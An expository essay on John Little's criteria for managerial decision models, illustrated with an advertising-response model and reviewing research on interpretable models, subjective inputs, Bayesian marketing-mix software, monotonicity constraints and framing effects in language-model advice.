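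Across 22 datasets, simple rules rivalled the accuracy of complex models that used far more information. The case studied most closely was judges' decisions on whether to release defendants before trial. A rule with two factors, the defendant's age and record of missed court dates, performed about as well as a random forest (a method that combines many decision trees) using all the available information. By one estimate, judges who followed the simple rule could detain about half as many people with no appreciable rise in missed court dates. This estimate is less certain than the comparison between the models, because nobody observed what the detained defendants would have done if released.

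More recent work has tested somewhat richer models that users can still inspect. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared seven versions of the generalized additive model with seven standard machine-learning methods on 20 datasets. An additive model draws one curve for each factor and adds up the results, so a user can look at each curve separately, much as Groovy's manager can with his advertising curve. Kruschel and colleagues found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for data in tables.

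### Many models that fit equally well

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2019), a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that for many datasets, a large number of quite different models predict almost equally well. If this set of models is large and varied enough, it probably includes a simple one, and the builder's task is to find it.

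Rudin's best-known example is a rule that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On data from one Florida county, the rule was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score used in American courts that, by her account, draws on more than 130 factors.

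Each is right in only about two cases out of three, which may partly explain why the simple rule can keep up. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts with Noise* that noisy outcomes tend to enlarge the set of models that perform almost equally well. If rearrest depends largely on chance, a complicated model can predict it little better than a simple one.

Marketing data are noisy too, which should make it easier to find a simple model of sales. But a builder can't choose among near-equal models on predictive accuracy alone, because in Chen and Lim's simulations the model that predicted sales better often gave a worse estimate of what advertising earned.

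Rudin's argument works best when each factor means something on its own, as age and prior offences do. A user can learn almost nothing from a single pixel about whether a photograph shows a tumour, and the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. A short rule over pixels or words is therefore unlikely to perform as well as a large neural network. Rudin doesn't accept that such systems must be black boxes. Her group has built image classifiers that compare parts of a new picture with parts of earlier ones and show the user the matches. But a large network still does the comparing, so the classifier is easier to question but not simple in Little's sense.

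### Do people use simple models better?

Little wanted simplicity for the user's sake, and the accuracy of simple models doesn't prove that he was right about users. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein, Hofman and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, a series of experiments with 3,800 participants in all. In the main design, people estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, but the model used all eight for some participants and only two, the floor area and the number of bathrooms, for others. Half of each group could see the model's factors and their weights, while for the other half the model was a black box.

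After some practice, participants guessed what the model would predict for each new apartment. They then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. People who could see the two-factor model were the best at guessing its predictions, as Little would have expected. But they did not follow the model more closely than the others.

The experimenters also included apartments on which the model made large mistakes. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high. Participants who could see how the model calculated its prices were worse at noticing and correcting such errors than those given a black box. The experimenters tentatively attribute this to information overload. People who are busy following the calculation may pay less attention to what is unusual about the apartment.

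This result is a serious problem for the view that a manager who can see how a model works will catch its mistakes. It is weaker evidence against Little's whole method, because the participants were online workers who saw the model for a few minutes, had no part in building it and could not change its inputs. Little's MEDIAC users prepared the inputs themselves and looked into any result that surprised them. The experiment does suggest that builders should test whether users catch errors, since users may miss them even when the screen shows a short formula.

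Managers may also have reasons to keep parts of a model vague. *DISCERN* (Khadpe, Le and colleagues, 2024) studied line managers at a large technology company, who make decisions about people they work with every day. The managers wanted tools that let them use anything from pure calculation to pure intuition, depending on the decision. They did not want to put exact public weights on competing objectives, because team members would then see who stood to gain or lose from each option, and agreement would be harder to reach. The study was small, and only four managers took part in its role-played decisions. But for such a manager, a scoring rule simple enough for the whole team to read could be harder to use than one that leaves the weights unstated.

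## Subjective inputs: turning judgments into numbers

Groovy's manager can't keep his opinions vague, as the managers at the technology company wanted to keep theirs, because ADBUDG needs four market shares to draw its curve and he has measured only the present one. He has to estimate the other three, which makes them subjective inputs. Little recalled in 2004 that his guideline on such inputs had attracted more research than any of the others, though interest faded as companies collected more data. Feinberg and colleagues write that Little's acceptance of subjective inputs led to "controversy and misunderstanding".

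### The value of a missing effect

Suppose the manager plans a promotion and has no record of what earlier promotions achieved. If he leaves it out of the model because any figure would be a guess, ADBUDG's index for non-advertising effects stays at 1.00, which amounts to predicting that the promotion will do nothing. He can't believe that if he is about to pay for it. If he expects the promotion to add between 5 and 15 percent, any number in that range represents his knowledge better than zero does.

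A bad estimate can still be worse than none. If the promotion really adds 5 percent, estimates of 3 or 8 percent are closer to the truth than zero, but 12 percent is further away. An estimate is better than zero whenever it has the right sign and is less than twice the size of the true effect. The argument for guessing is therefore weak when the manager doesn't know the direction of the effect, as with new packaging that might put off as many customers as it attracts.

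The manager could also run the model without the promotion and raise the forecast in his head. Little accepted that a model may supply only part of what a decision needs. But the manager would still be relying on a guess that nobody else could see or check afterwards.

Little argued for subjective inputs because people seemed to him to make better decisions than their data warranted. They could evidently combine many kinds of information into an overall judgment, and he wanted models to use that ability. He thought it most valuable for quantities that are hard to measure or can't be measured before the decision is due. Decision analysts already used subjective probabilities, and Little later described his proposal as a broader version of the same idea. With subjective inputs, model builders no longer had to assume, as was usual in econometrics (the statistical study of economic data), that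 one consistent database would contain every input and output.

Little wanted his models to represent the world correctly, so a manager's judgment can be wrong. W. T. Moran, by contrast, had argued in 1967 that a quantitative model can help people think even if its quantities do not match real ones.

### Personal models and biased judgments

Little conceded that subjective inputs make a model personal to whoever supplied them, and that to everyone else it looks more fragile and less trustworthy than a model built entirely on measurements. But he argued that it may be more robust, because it is more complete and closer to the real world.

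That reply doesn't help a company whose managers disagree. If two of them would answer the questions about Groovy differently, the company has two models and probably two best budgets, and neither manager can prove the other wrong. A new manager who takes over the saved file also inherits the previous manager's opinions, and can't tell from the numbers alone that 1.95 is a judgment while 1.86 was measured.

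Judgments can also err consistently in one direction. A product manager who wants a larger budget has a reason to overestimate what 50 percent more advertising would achieve. An honest manager may make the same mistake if he remembers one successful campaign better than two failures. Runge, Skokan and Zhou (2024), in *Packaging Up Media Mix Modeling*, warn that strong preconceptions and poor incentives can keep a company from accepting the least biased result. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people make better decisions with a model they have calibrated by judgment.

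### Asking for a number

Groovy's manager has no opinion about the value of g, but he has watched market shares for years, so ADBUDG's questions are about shares. A good question also specifies the conditions. The manager can estimate what Groovy's share would be next quarter with $729,000 of advertising and nothing else changed, but he can't give a numerical answer to "How well does our advertising work?"

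Little's group also recovered judgments from a plan a manager had already written. Before one brand's quarterly review, they entered the annual plan's assumptions about seasonality, promotion and advertising into the model. They estimated the response to advertising from judgment and past sales, then adjusted the parameters slightly until the model reproduced the plan's forecasts. They took the result as a reasonable indication of how the product manager had thought the market worked when he wrote the plan. But a plan has only one level of advertising for each quarter, so many response curves could reproduce it.

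A company can reduce the errors peculiar to one person by asking several people and averaging their answers. If n people make errors of typical size s, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, the typical error of the average is

s × √((1 + (n − 1) × r) / n)

Suppose five people each estimate Groovy's share and are typically off by 0.03 points. If their errors are unrelated, the average of their estimates is typically off by 0.013 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically off by 0.023 points, and asking a hundred people would reduce that only to 0.021.

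People should therefore write down their answers separately, before the most senior person gives an opinion. Choosing people who know different things also helps. A salesperson and a market researcher are less likely to make similar errors than two product managers who share an office.

When people answer separately, nobody learns what the others know. The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, lets people share information without a face-to-face debate. Each person first answers alone. A coordinator then sends everyone a summary, typically the middle answer, the spread and the reasons behind the extreme answers, without revealing who gave them. Everyone answers again, and the rounds continue until the answers settle.

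For example, four people might estimate Groovy's share with 50 percent more advertising as 1.90, 1.94, 1.95 and 2.07 percent. The person who answered 2.07 explains that Groovy once raised its advertising by half in Ohio and its share there jumped. Another participant replies that a competitor had run out of stock in Ohio that month. In the next round, the four answer 1.93, 1.94, 1.96 and 1.98 percent. The median moves only from 1.945 to 1.95, but the highest estimate falls because the stockout made the Ohio result weaker evidence for the effect of advertising.

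Answers can also converge because people dislike disagreeing with the group, so agreement in the last round is weak evidence of accuracy. The coordinator should keep the first-round answers, which show how much people disagreed before they saw the summary.

### The Syntex sales force

In work that began in 1982, the pharmaceutical company Syntex Laboratories used a modified Delphi procedure for a much larger decision: how many salespeople to employ and how to deploy them. *Sales Force Sizing and Deployment Using a Decision Calculus Model at Syntex* (Lodish, Curtis and colleagues, 1988) describes how a team of managers and salespeople estimated the response functions. The model builders designed the models and the estimation procedure around constraints specific to Syntex and its data.

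According to DecisionPro's *Syntex Video*, the model covered the next three years. It recommended a much larger sales force, with more time for some products and parts of the market and less for others. Syntex significantly enlarged its sales force and tried to change its deployment. Lodish and colleagues also credit the models with helping to shift the company towards more promising product markets.

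For every Syntex product, the original response functions, based on the team's judgments, predicted sales two years ahead significantly better than the company's existing forecasts did. This is good evidence that the team knew something the existing forecasts left out. It is weaker evidence about the response curves, because each product's sales tested its curve only at the level of effort the product actually received. The existing forecasts may also have assumed the old sales force, and would then have left out the effect of enlarging it. And there was no comparison with the simpler procedure of having the same people forecast sales directly in Delphi rounds.

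Lodish and colleagues report that the decision raised annual sales by a continuing $25 million, or 8 percent. There was no control group, so this figure depends on an estimate of what Syntex would have sold without the change, which the reported numbers imply was a little over $300 million a year. A company that hires many more salespeople will probably sell more even if its model is poor. To isolate the model's contribution, we would need to know what Syntex would have decided without it.

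DecisionPro describes the $25 million as profit and gives a benefit-to-cost ratio of 1000 to 1 for developing and implementing the model. The paper's abstract describes the $25 million as sales, and Syntex had to pay for the drugs and the extra salespeople out of that revenue. If the ratio refers to one year's $25 million, it implies a cost of about $25,000, which can't include the larger sales force. The people reporting the success also had an interest in it. Lodish and one of his three coauthors were affiliated with Information Resources, a marketing data company, and the other two worked for Syntex and Sola-Syntex.

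### How one wrong answer spreads

Groovy's manager said that 50 percent more advertising would give the brand 1.95 percent of the market. He could easily have been wrong by 0.03 points, which is only 87,000 units in a quarter when Groovy sells 5.4 million. The table shows how that error would change the prediction for doubling the budget for one quarter, with the other answers held fixed. Profit is measured over four quarters, relative to leaving the budget unchanged.

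| Answer for 50% more advertising | g | Share at double the budget | Change in profit, four quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.92% | 1.67 | 1.97% | +$346,000 |
| 1.95% | 2.36 | 2.03% | +$761,000 |
| 1.98% | 3.00 | 2.08% | +$1,135,000 |

An error of less than 2 percent in the manager's answer changes the predicted profit by about half in either direction, because profit depends on the difference between the answer and the present share. That difference is only 0.09 points, so an error of 0.03 is a third of it. Doubling the budget then goes beyond the spending level the manager was asked about, and the curve magnifies the error.

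The manager probably knows least about saturation, but at this budget his answer about it matters less. If he had put the maximum at 2.15 or 2.35 percent instead of 2.25, the predicted share at double the budget would be 2.02 or 2.04 percent. The gap widens for very large budgets, with predictions of 2.13 and 2.27 percent at five times the present spending. For a permanent budget change, his answer about the very long run matters most, because a loyal core of customers greatly reduces the eventual gain.

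Errors in the other indexes multiply together. A manager who is 5 percent too optimistic about the promotion, the packaging and the weakness of competitors will forecast a share about 16 percent too high. If he is too optimistic about some and too pessimistic about others, the errors will partly cancel.

A decision can be safe even when the forecast behind it is uncertain. Raising advertising by 50 percent for one quarter is profitable over four quarters as long as it brings the share to at least about 1.893 percent. A manager who can't choose between estimates of 1.92 and 1.98 percent may still be confident that the share would be above 1.90. If he isn't, this is the estimate he most needs to replace with a measurement.

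### Averaging the manager with the model

A manager can also keep his judgment out of the model and average his own forecast with the model's. If the model predicts sales of 10,000 units and he expects 12,000, the company plans for 11,000. *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (Blattberg and Hoch, 1990) tested such combinations in five business forecasting situations, using simple models built from company databases.

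The combination of model and manager beat either alone in all five. Blattberg and Hoch measured accuracy by R², the proportion of the variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for, and used cross-validation, which tests a model on cases not used to fit it. The combination raised R² by an average of 0.09, or 16 percent, over the better single forecast, which implies an increase from roughly 0.56 to 0.65. They also assessed the simple rule in their subtitle, "50% Model + 50% Manager".

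This is consistent with the studies in which Dawes found that simple rules predicted better than human judges, because a less accurate forecast can still improve the average if its errors are different. A manager's errors may differ from the model's because, for example, he knows about a competitor's coming promotion that isn't in the database. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, averaging makes the typical error 29 percent smaller when the forecasts are equally accurate, and it still helps until the manager's errors are about 1.7 times as large as the model's. Beyond that, the company would do better to use the model alone or give the manager less weight.

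*Man vs. Model?* (1990), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, compared four prominent economic forecasters who adjusted their models by judgment with three models that ran mechanically. The adjusted forecasts tended to be more accurate overall. More often than not, they were also more accurate than the same models' unadjusted forecasts, although both comparisons had important exceptions.

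Groovy's manager can't solve his budget problem this way, because an averaged forecast of next quarter's sales at the present budget doesn't show what a larger budget would earn. He would have to make his own forecasts for several budgets, which would amount to another response curve. He would also have less chance to learn from his mistakes than an economic forecaster, who soon sees whether each prediction was right. The manager may never find out what would have happened at a budget the company did not try.

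### Judgments as priors

Little recommended a procedure that J. Scott Armstrong had used to forecast camera sales. Armstrong first set every parameter by judgment. He then estimated each one using as many datasets and kinds of analysis as he could, and combined the results by formal methods. The judgments were often close to the estimates from data.

Many current marketing mix models use Bayesian statistics to combine judgment with data. The user first states a prior, which describes how plausible different values of a parameter are before the model uses the data. The software then updates the prior using the sales records. *Open-Source Media and Marketing Mix Modeling* (Runge and Pauwels, 2026) compares the free packages Meridian (from Google), Robyn (from Meta) and PyMC-Marketing. Meridian and PyMC-Marketing are Bayesian. In Meridian, users can enter business knowledge or the results of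 an experiment as a prior on the return on investment (ROI) of an advertising channel, such as television or online search.

In the simplest case, the revised estimate is a weighted average:

revised estimate = (m / s² + x / e²) / (1 / s² + 1 / e²)

Here m is the manager's judgment and s is his uncertainty about it, while x is the estimate from sales records and e is the uncertainty of that estimate. The smaller the uncertainty, the greater the weight. (The actual packages use more complicated distributions and many parameters at once, but the principle is the same.)

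Suppose a manager believes that each dollar of television advertising brings in $3 of extra revenue, while the estimate from sales records alone is $1. The company keeps 50 cents of every extra dollar of revenue as profit before advertising costs, so it needs at least $2 of extra revenue for each advertising dollar to break even. The table shows the revised estimate for a confident manager and an unsure one, first with noisy sales records and then with much better ones.

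| Manager's uncertainty | Noisy records (e = $1.50) | Better records (e = $0.30) |
|---|---|---|
| Confident (s = $0.50) | $2.80 | $1.53 |
| Unsure (s = $3.00) | $1.40 | $1.02 |

When the records are noisy, the prior determines whether television appears to make money. The two managers have the same data and the same best guess, and differ only in how sure they claim to be. With better records, both estimates fall below $2, but the confident manager's is still well above the unsure one's.

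Noisy records are common in marketing. Runge and Pauwels note that companies often vary their spending too little for a model to estimate the effects well, and that they tend to advertise more around holidays, when sales would rise anyway. If a company always raises television and search advertising together, a model can't separate their effects using the records alone. The priors may then largely determine how the model divides credit between the two.

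A strong prior is reasonable if it comes from a good experiment, because the experiment should outweigh noisy records. But someone could enter a hunch with the same confidence. A company can rerun the model with a less certain prior to see how much the estimate depends on it.

Users who don't choose a prior get the software's default, so they rely on the judgment of the people who wrote the software. Runge and Pauwels rate the risk from automation in Meridian as high, because its default priors make a Bayesian model easier to run but also easier to misuse.

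### Experiments and preferences in Robyn

Robyn has no priors. Runge and colleagues, two of whom work at Meta, explain that it generates many candidate models and scores them on up to three kinds of error. These include how badly a candidate fits past sales and its average percentage error against trusted results, preferably from experiments. If an experiment found that search advertising returns $2 per dollar and a candidate estimates $3, the error is 50 percent.

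The third score expresses a judgment as a number. It measures the distance between each channel's share of spending and its share of the estimated effect, on the reasoning that companies tend to avoid extreme changes of strategy. Suppose a company puts 60 percent of its budget into television and 40 percent into search. In one candidate model, television accounts for half of advertising's estimated effect, and in another, a fifth. The score, which is the square root of the summed squared differences, is 0.14 for the first and 0.57 for the second. If they do equally well on the other two scores, Robyn ranks the first higher, which is a mistake if the television advertising is mostly wasted.

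Robyn also keeps every channel in the model, on the premise that all media activity has some effect, however small. Omitting promotion from ADBUDG set its effect to zero by default, whereas Robyn will usually assign some effect to a channel that has none.

By default, the three scores have equal weight. Runge and colleagues advise new users to start with the fit to past sales alone, then add the other scores and compare the results. Runge and Pauwels think this way of combining scores is much less well understood than priors, and warn that some of the resulting models may be fairly arbitrary.

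Robyn leaves people to choose among the best candidate models. They must choose one before the program will calculate a new budget from it, a requirement meant to limit interference from senior managers who favour a particular medium. Google and Meta also have an interest in the results, since they sell some of the advertising that their packages evaluate. Runge and Pauwels found no evidence in their review and testing that the packages favour the platforms' own advertising.

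## Robustness: keeping absurd answers out

Groovy's manager, like most people who supply subjective inputs, will get some of his estimates wrong. Little's second criterion, robustness, limits the effect of these errors by making it hard to get absurd answers from a model. In 2004, Little wrote that robustness also "prevents inconsistency". Feinberg and colleagues point out that people often use models to extrapolate, so a model has to give sensible answers for situations nobody has tried as well as reproduce what is already known.

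### Other meanings of the word

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers often call a model robust if it stays accurate when conditions change. Feinberg and colleagues have this in mind when they warn that AI which merely reacts to its data is vulnerable to changes in the market. Groovy's curve is not robust in this sense. If a rival launches a cheaper molasses and Groovy's advertising loses half its effect, ADBUDG will keep predicting shares from the old curve, and its predictions will be wrong even though they look reasonable.

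In computer security, a robust system withstands inputs designed to make it fail. For language models, these include "jailbreak" prompts, written to get around a model's safeguards. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) mentions them among the prompt changes that researchers have tested. ADBUDG does not protect against a manager who exaggerates his answers.

A choice can also be robust, meaning that it does fairly well under many different assumptions. *Decision-Making Under Contradictions* (2026), a post on marketing budgets, starts with a company whose sales model supports search advertising, while an experiment supports social media and a third system supports display. The baker has a smaller version of this problem if she doesn't know whether her leaflets can bring in at most 80 extra customers or at most 160. She gains $80 or $260 with 2,000 leaflets, and $60 or $270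 with 3,000. Choosing 2,000 could leave her $10 worse off than choosing 3,000, but choosing 3,000 could leave her $20 worse off than choosing 2,000, so 2,000 is the more robust choice.

### Straight lines and bounded curves

In the working paper, Little showed how reasonable research can lead to an absurd recommendation. A company tests two levels of advertising and fits a straight line to the results. The line may make sense statistically, but using it to set the advertising budget would mean spending either nothing or an infinite amount.

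Groovy has a share of 1.86 percent at its present budget, and the manager expects 1.95 percent with 50 percent more. On a straight line through these two points, every extra $486,000 adds 0.18 percentage points of share. In a single quarter, that added share earns about $355,000, so each extra $486,000 loses $131,000 and the best budget is zero. Over four quarters, with carry-over, it earns $1.32 million, so each extra $486,000 gains $834,000. Because the line never flattens, every further increase gains the same amount, and the best budget has no upper limit.

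The table compares the line with two curves through the same two points. The square-root curve is share = 1.46 + 0.40 × √a, where a is advertising relative to the present budget. It has diminishing returns but no ceiling. ADBUDG's curve also has a floor and a ceiling. The last row gives the one-quarter budget that maximizes profit over four quarters.

| Advertising | Straight line | Square-root curve | ADBUDG |
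|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.68% | 1.46% | 1.77% |
| Present budget | 1.86% | 1.86% | 1.86% |
| 50% more | 1.95% | 1.95% | 1.95% |
| 10 times present | 3.48% | 2.73% | 2.24% |
| 100 times present | 19.68% | 5.46% | 2.25% |
| Best budget | No limit | About 9 times present | About 3 times present |

These models differ only in the shape the builder chose, and measurements at the two known budgets cannot distinguish them. Diminishing returns prevent infinite spending, because eventually another dollar brings back less than a dollar, but the predicted share can still grow without limit. The ceiling limits the share at large budgets, and the floor limits it at small ones. Little (1979), reviewing models of total advertising and sales, supports both features, reporting that brands can have sales without advertising and that the response can be concave or S-shaped.

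To remedy the two-level test, Little kept its estimate for 50 percent more advertising and added a sensible minimum and maximum. He admitted that he could not prove in general that the answers would then be reasonable, but he proposed checking this for a particular manager and product by varying the inputs.

In ADBUDG, more advertising also never lowers the predicted share, provided the manager's answers are in order. Suppose he types 1.85 instead of 1.95 for the share at the larger budget. That is below the present share of 1.86, so the exponent g becomes −0.35, and the model predicts that Groovy will reach its maximum share of 2.25 percent if it stops advertising. The builder can prevent this by making the program reject answers that are out of order.

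### Monotonicity constraints

A machine-learning model may combine hundreds of small decision trees, so nobody can enter a minimum and maximum for each of its effects. But the builder can impose a monotonicity constraint, which requires that the prediction never fall, or never rise, as one input rises and the others stay the same. In a model of loan defaults, for example, the builder can ensure that a borrower with more debt relative to income never gets a lower predicted risk than an otherwise identical borrower.

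*What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev 2025) describes how two common programs, XGBoost and LightGBM, apply the monotonicity constraint. Each tree splits the borrowers into groups, for instance those with debts above and below 40 percent of income, and gives each group a score. The program rejects any split that would give the more indebted group a lower risk. It also limits the scores that later splits can assign, so they can't reverse the order. If every tree follows this rule, the sum of their scores does too.

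Koklev compared models with and without constraints on five public credit datasets, using three programs. One of his measures was AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. On the largest dataset, with 829,000 loans for training and constraints on three of eight inputs, AUC fell by an average of 0.1 percent. On a dataset with 7,352 Polish companies for training and constraints on 41 of 64 inputs, it fell by 2.4 percent.

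The constraints did much more harm to the Polish models' Brier score, which worsened by 12.9 percent. This score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. A bank that only ranks applicants could probably accept the small loss of AUC, but a bank that sets interest rates from the predicted probabilities has more reason for concern. Koklev suggests that constraints hurt performance when they conflict with the true relationships or when the constrained inputs are especially informative.

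A small loss of accuracy does not prove that a constraint is correct. A model can obey any monotonicity constraint by ignoring the constrained input, because a flat line neither rises nor falls. The constraint should therefore reduce accuracy no more than removing the input would, and that reduction may be very small if other inputs carry the same information. *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap* (2026) argues that reported accuracy losses largely reflect the unconstrained inputs and how researchers split the data. It still holds that such constraints improve extrapolation and make auditing easier.

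### Asthma and pneumonia

The builder also has to know which effects need a constraint. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks, which reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

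The project also tried a program that learned readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that kept these patients alive.

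The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same asthma pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, but they could not see what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received more intensive care and so appeared to be at low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression for use with patients. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single visible weight that they could change.

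Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, and fitted an additive model with graphs for single factors and a few pairs of factors. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, so on these data the readable model was no less accurate. The asthma graph again showed a lower risk. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also showed a lower risk, which the original researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that those patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive treatment.

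The graph for age showed risk falling after 100, probably because the dataset had very few patients that old. In a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) corrected this with a monotonicity constraint.

In the apartment-price experiments, people who could see a model's calculation were worse at catching its mistakes. The pneumonia researchers had an easier task in one respect because they examined the model itself before anyone used it and knew enough medicine to find the asthma rule suspicious. A readable model would have helped them less with an effect whose direction doctors could not have guessed.

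### Stress tests

Feinberg and colleagues write that Little wanted every model stress-tested before use. For example, if a model predicts a huge effect from a small change that a company may already have tried, the user should question the model.

Groovy's manager could start by testing extreme budgets. ADBUDG gives a plausible answer for one quarter, as the table shows, but a less plausible one if the extreme budget continues. The ceiling of 2.25 percent applies to a single quarter starting from the present share. With saturation advertising every quarter, the model adds 0.48 points each time and subtracts only 4.8 percent of the existing share. Groovy reaches 3.3 percent after a year and eventually 9.9 percent, more than five times its present share. If a loyal core would keep the share at 1.5 percent without advertising, the eventual figure is only 3.4 percent. This difference gives the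 manager a reason to recheck his answer about the long run, which he may have given without much thought.

A similar test works on models that nobody can read. Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, trained a model on 435 patients from a British trial to predict whether bladder cancer would return. They then worsened one input at a time for each patient, holding the others fixed, and checked whether the predicted risk fell. A more advanced tumour stage lowered it in 74 percent of the tests. The problem did not show up in the usual checks, including the match between predicted and actual rates, AUC, and a chart of which inputs mattered most. The chart ranked inputs by the size of their effects, so it did not show that some effects ran in the wrong direction.

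A model can be tested against historical cases. Weil criticised the usual practice of seeking the highest possible correlation between simulated and past values, whatever the model's purpose. A model can closely match ten years in which spending barely changed and still be useless for deciding whether to double the budget. Groovy's manager would learn more from one past quarter in which the brand stopped advertising or spent far more than usual. He should set ADBUDG's index numbers before he looks at that quarter's sales, because otherwise he could choose indexes to fit them.

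### When the wording changes the advice

Language models that give advice have no response curve to bound, and users can describe the same facts in many ways. Zhang, Cui and colleagues tested whether the description changes the advice in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026). They wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights, and asked seven language models whether to go ahead. One version of a scenario might give an 80 percent chance of success, and another a 20 percent chance of not succeeding.

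The models' recommendations (yes, no or uncertain) differed between the success and failure versions of the question in 32.4 percent of cases. Reversals between yes and no were rare, at 0.63 percent. The most common change was from uncertain in the success version to no in the failure version. The share of recommendations that changed ranged from 22 percent for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63 percent for GPT-4o-mini. Six of the seven models date from 2024 or 2025, so the figures may not hold for the strongest current models.

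Chance variation explains only a small part of this. In a follow-up with three of the models, answers differed 7 percent of the time when the identical question was repeated, compared with 34 percent when the framing changed. Repeating a question is therefore a poor test of robustness. *When Stability Fails* (2026) found the same problem when language models ranked genes. A model could give very stable answers each time one prompt was repeated, yet choose largely different genes for a similar prompt that was just as stable.

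Zhang and colleagues had most success when they stated both probabilities in the question. The recommendation then changed in only 6.7 percent of cases. Telling the models to work out both probabilities themselves reduced the figure only to 22.8 percent. ADBUDG avoids the problem in much the same way, by asking every manager the same questions in the same form.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), however, reworded 262 decision prompts and detected no reliable shift in how often four models put the subject of the decision first. But it compared overall rates, which can stay the same when answers change in opposite directions. Zhang and colleagues compared each pair of answers, so such changes could not cancel out.

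### Plausible but wrong

Bounds can make a model's mistakes harder to notice. If a new campaign could take Groovy to 3 percent next quarter, ADBUDG couldn't predict it, because the manager has set the maximum at 2.25. He would at least check his inputs if he saw a forecast of 19.68 percent, but 2.24 percent looks reasonable whether or not it is right. Curves that can only rise have a similar weakness. In *Market Response Modeling*, Kondo includes a possible response curve in which sales fall once effort passes a certain level. A model with a curve that can only rise would not show a company that it was losing sales by annoying its customers.

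A constraint can also remove a surprising result that is correct. If the pneumonia researchers had required asthma to raise the risk, their model would have been safer for deciding whom to admit, but they might have missed the evidence that intensive care was saving asthma patients. Caruana notes that the original model is correct for an insurer, who wants to predict how patients will fare under their usual treatment. The same prediction is dangerous only when a hospital uses it to change that treatment.

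The bladder cancer model has the same problem. In the trial, the cancer came back in 45 percent of patients at the earliest stage and only 28 percent at the next, so the unconstrained model had learned a real pattern in these patients. Abbas and colleagues think the most likely reason is that sicker patients received stronger treatment, though the trial lacked the data to test this directly. Their constraints removed every reversal, and AUC was 0.723 with them and 0.718 without. But the constrained model did not learn how much a worse stage raises the risk. It almost stopped using stage, which fell to 17th of 18 inputs in importance, so a doctor would be wrong to assume that the corrected model properly accounts for it.

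Builders can reduce this risk by fitting the model with and without the constraint and investigating where the results differ. For the bladder cancer model, that means finding out how doctors treated the patients at each stage. Rewording tests need a similar follow-up, because a language model may give the same bad advice under every wording. Zhang and colleagues measured only consistency, since most of their scenarios had no agreed right answer.

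## Control: steering the model without deceiving oneself

A model that gives only plausible answers can still give one that the manager using it doesn't believe. He then needs to find out which input caused that answer and what would change it. This is ease of control, the third criterion in *Models and Managers*. Little described it in 2004 as knowing what happens when the manager turns the input knobs. Feinberg and colleagues add that he should know both how to get the output he is aiming for and why he gets it.

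### Working backwards from the answer

Suppose Groovy's manager has to show that an extra $243,000 of advertising will pay for itself within the quarter. On his own estimate of 1.95 percent, it won't. He can use back-solving, which means starting from the wanted output and finding the inputs that would produce it:

required share = present share + extra cost / (contribution per unit × product class sales)

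= 1.86% + 243,000 / (0.68 × 290,000,000) = 1.86% + 0.123% = 1.983%

He can now ask whether 1.98 percent is believable. His present spending of $486,000 adds only 0.09 points. The increase is half that amount and would have to add another 0.123 points to pay for itself, so each extra dollar would have to be 2.7 times as effective as the average dollar he spends now. His estimate of 1.95 percent already assumes that each extra dollar is twice as effective. Unless he has a reason to expect more, he should stop claiming that the increase pays for itself within a quarter and base his case on the full year, over which a much smaller gain is enough.

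The increase would also produce the same profit if each unit contributed $0.93 instead of $0.68, or if people bought 397 million units of molasses a quarter instead of 290 million. But the manager can check those two figures against the accounts and sales records. His estimate of the share is a judgment, so it is the easiest of the three to change.

Current software usually calls this goal seeking. Gathani, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications*, give the example of a bank that asks what changes would bring the share of customers who leave below 20 percent. The user has to distinguish choices from beliefs. Groovy's manager can choose his budget, so solving for it gives him a plan, but solving for customers' response, which he can't choose, only gives him a condition that must hold for the plan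 to work.

### Little's reply to the obvious objection

A manager who wants the larger budget can type 1.98 instead of 1.95 and show his boss the resulting forecast. Little raised this objection in the working paper, admitting that it sounds bad if a user can get almost any answer he likes, since people expect a model to represent objective truth.

He replied that most managers would try for objective accuracy wherever they could get it. When they couldn't, which was most of the time, he wanted the parameters to represent the operation as the manager saw it. He thought managers would be afraid to use a model they couldn't control, and he did not expect them to abuse that control, because they were looking for help.

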